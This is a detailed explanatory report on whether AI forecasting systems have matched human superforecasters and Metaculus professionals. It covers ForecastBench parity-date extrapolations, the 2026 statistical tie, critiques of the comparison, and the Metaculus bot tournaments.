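This lets the institute compare the superforecasters with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, even though they had no questions in common, because older models answered both sets of questions. Suppose an older model was 0.04 worse than the superforecasters on the 2024 questions, and GPT-4.5 was 0.02 better than that model on later ones. GPT-4.5 would then be about 0.02 worse than the superforecasters.

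The reasoning works only if the older model forecasts as well in the later rounds as it did in 2024. It will probably do worse as its knowledge goes out of date, which makes the later questions look harder than they are and the new model look better than it is. Dominus notes that the institute limits this problem by no longer using a model to estimate difficulty once its training data are more than a year old. On market questions, a new model can instead look worse than it is, because if markets have become more accurate since 2024, it has to forecast better to gain the same lead over the market price.

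### From scores to a date

With adjusted scores in hand, the calculation has five steps:

1. Plot the models' scores against their release dates.
2. Keep the models that set a new record, since the aim is to predict the best AI system rather than the average one.
3. Fit a straight line to those points, usually by making the total squared distance between the line and the points as small as possible.
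4. Find where the line meets the superforecasters' score. If the line starts at *a* and falls by *b* each year, it reaches a target *S* after (*a* − *S*) / *b* years.
5. Resample to get an interval. Draw a new set of models at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, then fit the line again and note the new date. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the dates form the interval.

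In October 2025 GPT-4.5 led the AI systems with an adjusted score of 0.101, and the superforecasters had 0.081. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated that the best AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. Dividing the gap of 0.020 by 0.016 gives 1.25 years, or 15 months.

The parity date depends on when the 15 months start, which is not obvious. Counting from GPT-4.5's release puts parity in May 2026, and counting from the October announcement puts it in January 2027. The institute's fitted date was November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

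The simple division gives a different answer because it starts from GPT-4.5's score, which is not on the trend line. The line falls by 0.016 a year and reaches parity in November 2026, so it would have been at about 0.109 in February 2025. GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, so it was about six months ahead of the trend when it came out. Extending the fitted line does not require later models to keep this lead.

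The institute also fitted each type of question separately, which gave dates of June 2026 for dataset questions and March 2026 for market questions. Both are earlier than the overall date. This is possible because one model has to do well on both types to set an overall record, and different models led on each. OpenAI's o3 was the best on dataset questions, and GPT-4.5 was the best on market questions.

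The market date is also less trustworthy because GPT-4.5 mostly copied the prices it saw. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and it gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions. A model that copies prices has little room to improve, and the best market scores on the tournament leaderboard were improving by only 0.015 a year. Models that could not see the prices were improving by 0.036 a year, though from a much worse starting point.

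### How the date moved

Researchers have calculated several dates in this way, and they differ by more than seven years.

| When | Scores used | Date of parity |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | ForecastBench, including unresolved questions | December 2028 |
| June 2025 | ForecastBench, resolved questions only | May 2034 |
| October 2025 | ForecastBench, adjusted Brier score | November 2026 |
| January 2026 | ForecastBench, adjusted Brier score | October 2026 |
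| March 2026 | ForecastBench, adjusted Brier score | March 2027 |
| March 2026 | ForecastBench, Brier Index | May 2027 |
| May 2026 | Metaculus, models with a simple prompt | June 2027 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, with an allowance for scaffolds | About January 2027 |

The two dates from June 2025 come from *Forecasting AI Forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong. At the time, ForecastBench gave provisional scores to unresolved market questions by comparing each forecast with the platform's latest crowd forecast. The projected date for parity was 2028 with these questions included and 2034 without them. The post warned that both dates would be "wildly off" because each line had only three points. Its author expected parity around mid-2026, partly because better scaffolds would speed up progress.

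The post also used computing power as the horizontal axis. Karger and colleagues had found that models trained with more computing power forecast better, and their trend line reached the superforecasters' score at 6.5 × 10²⁶ calculations. The upper end of the 95% interval was almost 900 times the lower end. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, had used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ calculations, and the computing power used to train the largest models was growing 4.9-fold a year. At that rate, the largest models would have reached the target within about three months. In October the best AI system was still well behind the superforecasters, so either computing power grew more slowly or it helped less than the trend line implied.

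The slip between January and March 2026 is harder to explain. By March the best AI systems scored 0.103 and the superforecasters 0.086, a gap of 0.017. One of those systems was a version of Grok 4.20 from October 2025, and the gap was almost exactly what the institute's earlier line had projected for October. Progress was therefore on schedule, but the parity date still moved back by several months, probably because the other points on the line had moved. Adjusted scores change as more questions resolve, and even the superforecasters' score had risen from 0.081 to 0.086, although they had made no new forecasts.

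The further move to May came entirely from a change of scale. In March the institute adopted the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. The superforecasters scored 70.6 and the best AI systems 67.9. The new scale does not change the ranking, but a trend that is straight in Brier scores is curved in the Brier Index, so a straight line fitted to the index reaches the superforecasters' score on a different date. Kučinskas and colleagues said they had no strong evidence that progress was closer to a straight line on one scale than on the other.

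The Forecasting Research Institute announced parity in July 2026, which was within the October estimate's interval and four months before its central date. But by parity the institute meant a statistical tie, while the line was meant to predict when the scores would be equal.

### Scott Alexander's estimate from Metaculus scores

The last two dates in the table come from a different test. Metaculus runs the major models with the same simple prompt on most of its open questions and gives each model a skill score, with the older GPT-4o set at zero. It then fits a line to the scores of the record-setting models by release date, much as the institute does. *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's review of its own research, put the best model about 16 points behind the professional forecasters and extended the line to reach parity around June 2027.

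These models have less help than the bots that developers enter in tournaments, so the calculated date is probably too late for AI as a whole. The review found that the five best bots with scaffolds in the autumn 2025 tournament beat a plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. The best plain models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold added as much as roughly nine months of progress.

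In a July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander added those nine months to the trend. The trend line for plain models was at about 23 points, and nine more months at 0.9 points a month put the best bots at about 31. The professionals were at 36. Closing that five-point gap at the same rate would take a little under six months, which puts parity around January 2027.

The date depends heavily on how many points a scaffold is assumed to add. Parity is about nine months away if a scaffold adds 5 points, and about two months away if it adds 11. The true gain could be smaller than the review's figure, because the review selected the five bots that had done best, and some of their lead was probably luck. It could also be larger, because the estimate was about nine months old and several people in the field told Alexander that scaffolds had improved since.

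Wilson reported a near-tie in December, which suggests that six months was, if anything, too long. But that result was for a team of the ten best bots, which should be more accurate than the single bot whose strength Alexander was estimating.

### How far to trust the line

With so few points, a small change in one score can move the date by years. Suppose three record-setting models come out a year apart and score 0.130, 0.120 and 0.115, and the target is 0.085. The fitted line reaches the target 5.9 years after the first model. If the third model had scored 0.110, it would take 4.5 years, and if it had scored 0.120, 8.7 years. The worse score moves the date twice as far as the better one because a flatter line takes much longer to reach the target. Kučinskas and colleagues had more data, but still only a small number of models over about two years.

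They also caution that their intervals cover uncertainty about where the straight line should go, but not the possibility that progress won't follow a straight line. At 0.016 a year, the October 2025 line would reach a Brier score of zero, or perfect foresight, around the end of 2031. Some events are too uncertain for anyone to predict perfectly, so improvement has to slow down before the score reaches zero.

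The parity date depends on whether AI progress slows before AI matches the superforecasters, who scored 0.081 (lower is better). GPT-4 scored 0.131 when it came out in March 2023, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 about 23 months later. A straight line through those two scores reaches 0.081 in May 2026. If instead no forecaster can do better than 0.05, and AI closes a constant share of the remaining distance each month, a curve through the same two scores reaches 0.081 around March 2027. If the limit is 0.07, the curve gets there around January 2028. We can't tell from two scores which of these is right, and a few more would not help much, because the curves stay close together until AI is near the limit.

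Progress could also be faster than the trend line. Better scaffolds add to the gains from better models, but Metaculus measured the trend only in plain models. The institute's charts also lag slightly behind the newest models because the institute waits 50 days before adding a model to the tournament leaderboard.

The superforecasters' score, which is the target, is also uncertain. Their first score of 0.096 had a 95% interval from 0.076 to 0.116. Some of that uncertainty comes from which questions the researchers happened to pick, and the difficulty adjustment should remove part of it. But even an error of 0.005 in the superforecasters' score would move the parity date by about four months at the October rate of progress.

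Dominus found another weakness in the published figures. The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts dated from July 2024. The market questions in the whole pool had become harder on average, and the formula adds their average difficulty back to every forecaster's Brier score. This leaves the gaps between forecasters unchanged, but the Brier Index takes a square root, which makes the same gap smaller when the questions are harder. A parity date based on the index can therefore change even when neither people nor AI have got better or worse.

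Superforecasters may have improved since 2024. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the institute is comparing AI systems that keep improving with a fixed snapshot of human forecasters. Forecasters can now use AI themselves, and the Metaculus review cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, raised accuracy by 24 to 28%. Superforecasters might gain much less. If AI help cut their Brier score by only a tenth, from 0.081 to about 0.073, the October 2025 line would reach them six months later.

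The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts "grows less reliable over time", and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. If the superforecasters use AI in that round, the new baseline will partly measure how well people and AI forecast together.

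## Have AI systems matched superforecasters on the main benchmark?

The best AI systems caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench during 2026. In April, the superforecasters still led on both dataset and market questions. AI systems matched them on dataset questions in May, and on June 29, according to Dominus, an entry from Cassi AI overtook them on market questions. On July 16, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall.

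Ten days earlier, the superforecasters were still first overall, with 69.3 on the Brier Index (higher is better). Lightning Rod, a company that competes on the leaderboard, reported this score in its blog post *ai reaches human superforecaster range* (2026). Its system, Foresight-v3, was fourth with 67.7, so the leading AI systems were less than two points behind the superforecasters.

### What a statistical tie means

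For each gap, the institute resampled the results to calculate a p-value, which is the chance that the superforecasters would lead by at least the observed margin if the AI system were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's entry, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually call a gap real only if the p-value is below 0.05, so all four systems count as tied with the superforecasters.

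The case for having matched superforecasters is stronger for Cassi than for the other AI systems. If two forecasters were equally good, chance would often produce a gap as large as the one between Cassi and the superforecasters, but it would produce one as large as Google DeepMind's only about one time in seven.

Even a high p-value does not prove that two forecasters are equal. In April the 95% interval for the overall score was 69.2 to 72.7 for the superforecasters and 66.9 to 69.0 for Cassi's entry at the time. With that much uncertainty, a rough calculation suggests that a system truly one point worse than the superforecasters would be counted as tied with them about three times in four, and a system two points worse about two times in five. At the rate of progress the institute measured in October 2025, AI systems would take between four and five months to improve by one point.

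To show that two forecasters are equally good, a researcher has to choose the largest difference that would not matter and then gather enough questions to rule out anything larger. The institute said that AI had "likely" reached parity and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### How Cassi's system works

Cassi's system is a scaffold around language models made by other companies. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, described the version that was on the leaderboard in January 2026:

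1. The system breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them.
2. It runs the searches through Tavily, a web search service for AI programs, and discards results that are irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several models make forecasts from what is left. In that version they were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.
4. Another language model reads their reasoning and produces a single forecast.
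5. On market questions, the system compares this forecast with the market price. If the two are far apart, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it.

Cassi does not correct the final probabilities for over- or underconfidence, because it found that current models are already fairly well calibrated. The version that tied with the superforecasters in July has the same overall design, but gathers and organises information better and makes more use of data sources.

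The comparison with the market price improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, a large gain given that superforecasters then led the best AI systems by 0.017. The rest of the scaffold may matter less, because a simpler system from xAI was level with Cassi in January. xAI gave its Grok model the question, web search, search of the social network X and a tool for running code, then averaged eight forecasts.

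### Did the superforecasters have a fair chance?

Good Judgment replied eight days after the July announcement. It first raised the age of the human forecasts, a weakness the institute had already acknowledged. On market questions, the 2024 and 2026 results can be compared by how much each beat the market price. The superforecasters' Brier score on their 57 resolved market questions was 0.083, against 0.100 for the price on the day forecasts were due, a margin of 0.017. Cassi's May 2026 entry beat the market by 0.022 on later questions. The comparison is fair if the market was about as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024.

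Dominus checked one way the comparison might be unfair. Forecasters tend to do better against the market when the price is near 50%, and the superforecasters had more such questions than the AI systems did. Correcting for this barely changed the superforecasters' advantage, from 0.0173 to 0.0179. But we can't correct for the possibility that superforecasters would do better today than they did in 2024.

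Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters had worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". "Largely alone" is overstated, given the discussion stage, but the minimal updating is a weakness. ForecastBench scores only one forecast per question from each person or AI system, so a tie is weak evidence of how AI would compare with a team that follows a question for months.

The institute's July post described the superforecaster median as a reference point that AI might later exceed, and did not discuss teams. Good Judgment says it has not found AI equal to superforecasters in its client work, although it admits the sample is small. It also cited Metaculus's statement that its professionals had led the bots by a large margin, but that lead had almost disappeared in the summer results Wilson reported in December.

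A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 announcement pointed out, in the AI systems' favour, that the institute had compared a single language model with the median of a crowd. The reader suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people. The institute has kept the median as its target.

The leading AI systems also combine forecasts. Cassi uses several models, and xAI averages eight forecasts. But the gain can be modest. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) found that combining five runs of his own system raised its index by 1.2 points over a single run. Because the superforecaster median is harder to match than a single superforecaster, AI may have matched a single superforecaster, the standard Silver and Cowen had in mind, some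 time before July 2026.

### Do the questions suit AI?

The institute agrees with some members of its expert panel that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions. By mid-July, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. The top three were from a company called Torchcast. Entries typically appear there about ten days after submission, when few forecasts made more than a week ahead can have resolved, so the early rankings mostly reflect very short-range forecasting.

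Murphy's experiments support the idea that dataset and market questions test different abilities. Removing his system's data-fetching tools lowered its index on dataset questions by 2.8 points. Removing web search lowered its index on market questions by 8.4 points but made no clear difference on dataset questions. Doing well on dataset questions is still a real forecasting skill, but it has more to do with handling numbers than with following the news.

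The institute therefore attached more importance to Cassi's lead on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment answered that some market questions are really dataset questions, and cited two from the institute's own post: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The temperature question is a good example, because a forecaster can learn most of what there is to know from past records and the first weeks' readings. The Messi question is less convincing, because although it can be resolved from a database, forecasting it depends on how far each player's team will get, which can't be looked up in advance.

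A bigger problem is that many market questions are nearly settled when the AI systems receive them. Dominus found that half had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Good judgement can add little on these questions, and a forecaster who tries to improve on the price risks making a large mistake.

### Could the leaders have been lucky?

Anyone may enter an AI system in ForecastBench (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*). As of August 11, 2026, the benchmark had 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. With so many entries, the best score is probably partly due to luck, as one of the panel's respondents had warned. The institute said its results depend on which questions have resolved and could change as more do.

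Luck is a poor explanation for the July result as a whole, because systems from several companies tied with the superforecasters and Cassi had already been joint first among the AI entries in January. But luck could easily explain Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions. In August Cassi scored 76.6 to their 75.6, a difference of about 0.005 in Brier score. The 95% interval for Cassi's advantage over the market ran from about 0.006 to 0.040, and the superforecasters' ran from 0.002 to 0.035, an overlap large enough that the intervals give no reason to think Cassi is better.

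### Does AI add anything to the market price?

An AI system could earn a respectable score on market questions by repeating the price it sees, as GPT-4.5 mostly did. Good Judgment complained that nobody had examined whether the leading systems did more than this. Dominus, a pseudonymous writer, did so in August using the institute's published forecasts and scoring code. Repeating the price in the prompt would have earned a score of about 70.9 on market questions, and three-quarters of the 273 entries then on the leaderboard did no better.

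Dominus's best-known and harsher figure is that 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the price on the day forecasts were due. Describing this as the price the entries were given is slightly wrong, because the price in the prompt was ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077. Some of the 442 may have improved on the price they saw and still lost to the newer one.

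Even so, the leaderboard supports the general claim. Murphy reproduced the top of the leaderboard as of April 20, 2026. By Dominus's method, copying the price at that time scores about 74.8.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | 95% interval, market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 63.9 | 80.3 | 76.3 to 85.8 | 70.9 |
| Cassi | 61.5 | 75.8 | 73.5 to 78.7 | 67.9 |
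| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.5 | 75.6 | 74.0 to 77.2 | 67.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 61.8 | 75.2 | 71.2 to 80.1 | 67.8 |
| Foresight-32B | 61.1 | 74.9 | 70.3 to 79.8 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 74.5 | 72.3 to 76.8 | 67.2 |
| Copying the price (estimate) | – | 74.8 | – | – |

All five AI systems scored within about a point of the estimate for copying. That estimate falls inside each system's interval but outside the superforecasters' interval.

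Murphy also compared AI systems with the market price on identical questions, which avoids the need to adjust for difficulty. On 200 market questions from autumn 2025, the price scored 81.5 and Cassi's entry 82.0, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-5, Grok and Foresight did no better than the price either. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reached the same conclusion with other models, ranging from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.5. When given the price, all the models moved their forecasts towards it, but none reliably beat it.

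AI systems may still have something of their own to contribute. In Murphy's tests, the same model scored 67.8 on market questions when it had neither the price nor any tools. With web search but still no price, it scored 77.1, most of the way to the market's 81.5. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts, but this doesn't prove that it copied the price. When a price is already near 0 or 100%, an independent forecaster will often give almost the same number.

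Cassi's May 2026 entry seems to have done more than copy the market price. Judging by the scores in the table, it was 0.022 better than the price on the due date, while Cassi's earlier entry was about 0.002 worse. Taken alone, the May result has a p-value of 0.004. But among 527 entries, a few will look impressive by chance, and after Dominus applied a standard correction for this, no entry had demonstrably beaten the market.

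Dominus argues that Cassi should be exempt from the correction because the institute had singled it out three weeks earlier. This isn't quite convincing, because the institute had done so based on Cassi's high position on the same leaderboard, using mostly the same results. The exemption makes more sense for the superforecasters, who were the human comparison group from the start. Their advantage over the market has a p-value of 0.017.

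Two other systems offer some evidence that AI can improve on a market. Murphy's system beat the market price by 3.7 points on the autumn 2025 questions, but this was a back-test, and his filters did not catch every leak. In half of the test, a second AI model flagged possible leaks in the search results for 14 of the 76 questions on which the system searched the web. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested another system on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. That system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone.

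The superforecasters also saw the market price, which appeared on all 90 of their market questions. One of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Access to the price therefore doesn't make the comparison between people and AI unfair, but it makes both scores look more impressive than they are, because much of the accuracy came from the market.

Good Judgment says that superforecasters can spot a market's mistakes and AI cannot. Its evidence is a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions. By its account, the superforecasters beat the market, while the AI system did as well as the market and, by its own description, "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's forecast was in the low 90s and the AI system's was for a time below 90%.

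The superforecasters were right, but this is weak evidence. A forecast of 92% would have scored 0.006 on that question, only slightly worse than their perfect score of zero. The test was also a back-test, and it covered few decisions because it began in November 2024 and the Federal Reserve holds only eight scheduled meetings a year.

### The new superforecaster round

By December 5, the institute had published no results from its planned autumn round. Alexander's post of November 19, which he wrote after talking to people at the institute, still cited the July announcement. The institute also planned to update the dataset questions and add a format in which forecasters give a range of values instead of a yes-or-no probability.

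Good Judgment expects the new round to have the same main fault as the old one unless superforecasters can update their forecasts over time. It would prefer an open competition on questions chosen by decision-makers, with a public record of everyone's forecasts.

The new round may also take a long time to produce a clear result. Two years after the 2024 exercise, only 57 of its 90 market questions had resolved, which is a large part of why the superforecasters' score on them is so uncertain. Halving that uncertainty would take about 230 resolved questions, four times as many.

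## How do AI systems do against professional forecasters in live tournaments?

The other main test of AI forecasting is a series of tournaments that Metaculus has run since 2024. These tournaments meet some of Good Judgment's objections to ForecastBench, because people and AI systems forecast the same events at the same time and the human team can discuss the questions. The professionals won easily in the first half of 2025, but by summer 2026 the two sides were almost level.

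### How the comparison works

Metaculus runs bot tournaments called FutureEval. In the spring 2026 season, it scored 173 bots on 297 questions and also gave a random third of the questions to ten of its Pro forecasters. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1 (it was). More than half were yes-or-no questions, and the rest required a number or a choice among several options.

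The Pros had three days for each question. They could see and discuss one another's forecasts, but Metaculus hid those forecasts from the bots, which answered in the last 90 minutes. Metaculus scored only the forecasts standing when the question closed. Both sides could therefore draw on nearly the same news, although a bot might find something published after a Pro had last looked.

Metaculus chooses its Pros for their accuracy on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. They need not be superforecasters, but they are chosen in much the same way. The bots are competing with people who, as Metaculus noted in 2025, have AI tools to speed up their own research.

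Metaculus ranks all the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and takes the top ten as the bot team. Ranking them on the shared questions would tend to favor bots that had been lucky on the questions about to be scored. Metaculus then combines each team's forecasts in the same way, using the median for yes-or-no questions and an average of the probability distributions for numerical ones.

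The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to whatever actually happened:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

Suppose the Pros gave an event 80% and the bots gave it 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.70 / 0.80), or about −13. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.30 / 0.20), or about +41. A negative average means the bots were less accurate than the Pros, and zero means they were equally accurate.

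### The results so far

The table gives the whole series, using scores from Wilson, intervals from Metaculus and the first four p-values from *AI forecasting in 2026*. The last column converts each average into the probability that the bots would have given the actual outcome if the Pros had given it 70%.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | p-value | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
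| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.247 (one-sided) | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (estimate) | 0.935 (two-sided) | 69.8% |

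The last two p-values are not directly comparable because the spring test was only for whether the Pros were better, while the summer test was for a difference in either direction. A two-sided test would have given about 0.49 for spring. The summer score was closer to zero, but it is weaker evidence that the teams were equally good because its interval, which is estimated from the p-value, is wider.

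Metaculus warned that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie", because 99 questions are too few to establish one. The true gap would have had to be about 12 points in the second quarter of 2025, 5 in spring 2026 and 9 in summer 2026 for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the Pros were 1.25 points better, as the spring average suggests, Metaculus would need about 1,650 shared questions, nearly 17 seasons' worth, to have the same chance of detecting it.

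Combining the two 2026 seasons gives a slightly clearer estimate. An average that gives more weight to the more precise season puts the Pros ahead by about 1 point, with an interval from a Pro lead of 4.1 points to a bot lead of 2.1. Any remaining difference between the teams is probably small. Even if the Pros led by 4.1 points, a 70% forecast from them would correspond to about 67% from the bots.

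### Why the gap widened and then nearly closed

The bots appeared to fall further behind the professionals in the first half of 2025, although AI models were improving. One reason Metaculus suggested is that, after two seasons of only yes-or-no questions, it added numerical and multiple-choice ones, which the bots handled badly. In the second quarter of 2025 they scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions, −23.2 on numerical and −32.9 on multiple-choice. The new formats explain part of the decline but perhaps not all of it, since the yes-or-no score was still worse than either result from 2024.

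The other suggestion was that the Pros had improved. They told Metaculus that learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's methods had helped them more than AI tools had. There is some evidence that the bots were improving too. A bot that Metaculus ran on GPT-4o in every season finished 4th of 55 in the first, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. The comparison is imperfect because the bot's prompt, its news source and the model itself all changed slightly over the year.

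Chance may also explain the whole decline. The intervals for the first four seasons overlap so much that the true gap could have been about 15 points throughout.

The bots' score rose by almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, about four times the standard error of that change and too large a change to attribute to chance. Bots weren't compared with Pros in between, so we can't tell whether the gap closed steadily or all at once. The further move from −1.25 to −0.26 in summer means very little (p = 0.784).

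The bots improved on every type of question. In spring 2026 they scored −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and +3.5 on numerical ones, though each figure rests on a small sample. Their lead on numerical questions may partly reflect how forecasters enter their answers, since a program can specify a probability distribution exactly while a person has to shape one on a screen. Some developers also had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without making their forecasts more useful. When Metaculus noticed, it changed the format of such questions because it considered this an advantage unrelated to skill.

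In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. One possible explanation, which Metaculus has not tested, is that the Pros were usually a little more confident. In the earlier example, if the Pros' 80% is exactly right, they beat the bots' 70% four times out of five, but their average lead is only about 2.6 points because they lose the fifth question by 41.

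### One Pro against one bot

Silver and Cowen had a single superforecaster in mind, so individual results are a closer comparison than team results. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros beat every bot. In spring 2026, nine did, and two bots narrowly beat the tenth. Wilson reports that in summer four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, but the best bot outscored the other six, and Pros took only six of the top ten places.

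With 274 bots in the field, the one that finished first probably had some luck. In spring, however, the highest-placed bot against the Pros, GreeneiBot2, also won the main bot tournament, which consisted mostly of questions the Pros never saw. It averaged 20.5 points on the shared questions, while the ten Pros' averages ranged from 18.6 to 25.3. Its 95% interval of 14.4 to 26.5 covers all of the Pros' averages.

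The ranking can also understate a bot's accuracy, because it uses total points and bots sometimes leave questions unanswered. Preseen-Chestnut, one of Preseen's two entries, answered only 71 of the 99 shared questions and finished 15th. Its average score of 23.2 would have put it fifth, although the questions it answered may have suited it.

### Why a larger team of bots does worse

Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots did worse against the Pros in summer 2026 than the top ten did, scoring −12.08 compared with −0.26. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 70%, the full team's score would be equivalent to giving it 62%. One might expect the larger team to do better, since a human crowd usually beats most of its members.

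In the spring results, the best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Accuracy fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at about 50. Metaculus attributes the decline to the lower skill of the bots added later. Bots also tend to share models and news services, so their mistakes are less likely to cancel out than those of people who think independently.

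People can look at the same tournament and disagree about AI forecasting partly because the full field of bots is weak. A typical bot is still clearly worse than the Pros, but a small team of the best bots is hard to tell apart from them.

### What makes a bot accurate?

Metaculus's earlier conclusion that the model matters more than the scaffold has become less true. One of its own plain bots came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but the best plain bot came 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus's *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* suggests this is because differences in scaffolding matter much more once everyone uses the strongest models. By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 developers who answered the survey were using such a model.

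A good model is still necessary. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own, most of which differed only in the model they used. In a contest among these bots alone, the one using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came first with an average of 11.3 points. But newer models did not always score higher, and OpenAI's older o3 scored 8.5, almost the same as GPT-5.2.

Giving a model more time to reason helped more consistently. Metaculus tested eight models with standard and longer reasoning, and all eight scored higher with longer reasoning. GPT-5.1 rose from 4.6 points to 11.3. If longer reasoning made no difference, the chance of all eight improving would be 1 in 256, although the comparisons were not fully independent because they used the same questions. A year earlier the results had been mixed, and o3 had done worse with more reasoning.

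The evidence on whether research helps is more mixed. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test of another system in which removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse. But when Metaculus ran DeepSeek-R1 with eleven different research setups, no search service was clearly best, and the news service AskNews was not clearly better than no research. DeepSeek-R1 was an old model by then and may have made poor use of what it found. Search is also more informative for some questions than for others.

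Using several sources looked promising in autumn 2025, when prize winners used an average of 1.75 and the others used one. The correlation between the number of sources and the score was 0.42 that season, but only 0.19 in spring.

Other advice held up less well in a second survey. In the autumn survey, the more successful prize winners were more likely to stop their bots from giving extreme probabilities and to calculate base rates explicitly. When Metaculus surveyed developers again in spring, neither habit was clearly related to accuracy. The two surveys compared somewhat different groups, but their different results are a reason to distrust any single correlation. The spring analysis tested 33 features of about 40 bots for a relationship with accuracy. Chance alone would produce one or two results with a p-value below 0.05, and there were four. None remained significant after a correction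 for the number of tests, not even the strongest, which was using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast.

Combining several forecasts has better support, mainly because so much other forecasting research also finds that it helps. In autumn 2025, 86% of prize winners combined forecasts. Correcting a bot's habitual over- or underconfidence can also help. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a standard formula for this lowered the bots' Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from two earlier seasons. The benefit may be smaller for the newest models if they are already fairly well calibrated, as Cassi found with its own system. Pushing forecasts further from 50%, which had worked for the Good Judgment Project's crowd, was associated with lower scores in the spring survey, but that could also be chance.

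Much of the remaining difference comes from ordinary engineering mistakes. One successful developer lost 80 points on a single question because the program confused the units, and about 150 more by missing ten questions. The winning bot in spring averaged 19 points a question, so the units error alone lost about as many points as that bot earned on four questions. Bots also sometimes mistake an open question for one already settled and answer with near certainty.

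GreeneiBot2 has a more elaborate scaffold than Metaculus's plain bots. Its developer says that it runs several kinds of research at once and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle each question, so that a model can read them. It then forecasts several times and combines the answers. Metaculus repeats this description but doesn't credit any part of it for the bot's success. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots that season, so building a successful bot evidently doesn't require a large company.

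### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, including bots, and the bots' results have improved quickly. *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2025) quotes an article reporting that the best bot came 25th in the Cup that ended around June 2025. In the next Cup, Mantic's bot came eighth of 549, the first bot to reach the top ten. Preseen's bot finished third in spring 2026.

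On August 20, 2026, a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points. The standings de Neufville published had a human second with 621 and another third with 588, followed by the bots cassi and manticAI. These standings were interim, and a single question could have erased the 40-point lead, because a forecaster who gives 60% to something that happens gains about 40 points on a rival who gave it 40%.

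These rankings are less impressive than the size of the fields suggests. Ben Wilson, who runs the comparisons for Metaculus, pointed out in 2025 that most of the Cup's contestants were amateurs. Many also answer only some of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* shows how much this matters by following Metaculus's own bots, which use less scaffolding than the leading bots.

| Cup | Place among all entrants | Place among those who answered over 75% of questions |
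|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Autumn 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In spring 2026 the plain bot ranked in the top 3% of all participants, but in the lower half of those who had answered most of the questions. Everyone who beat it was in that smaller group.

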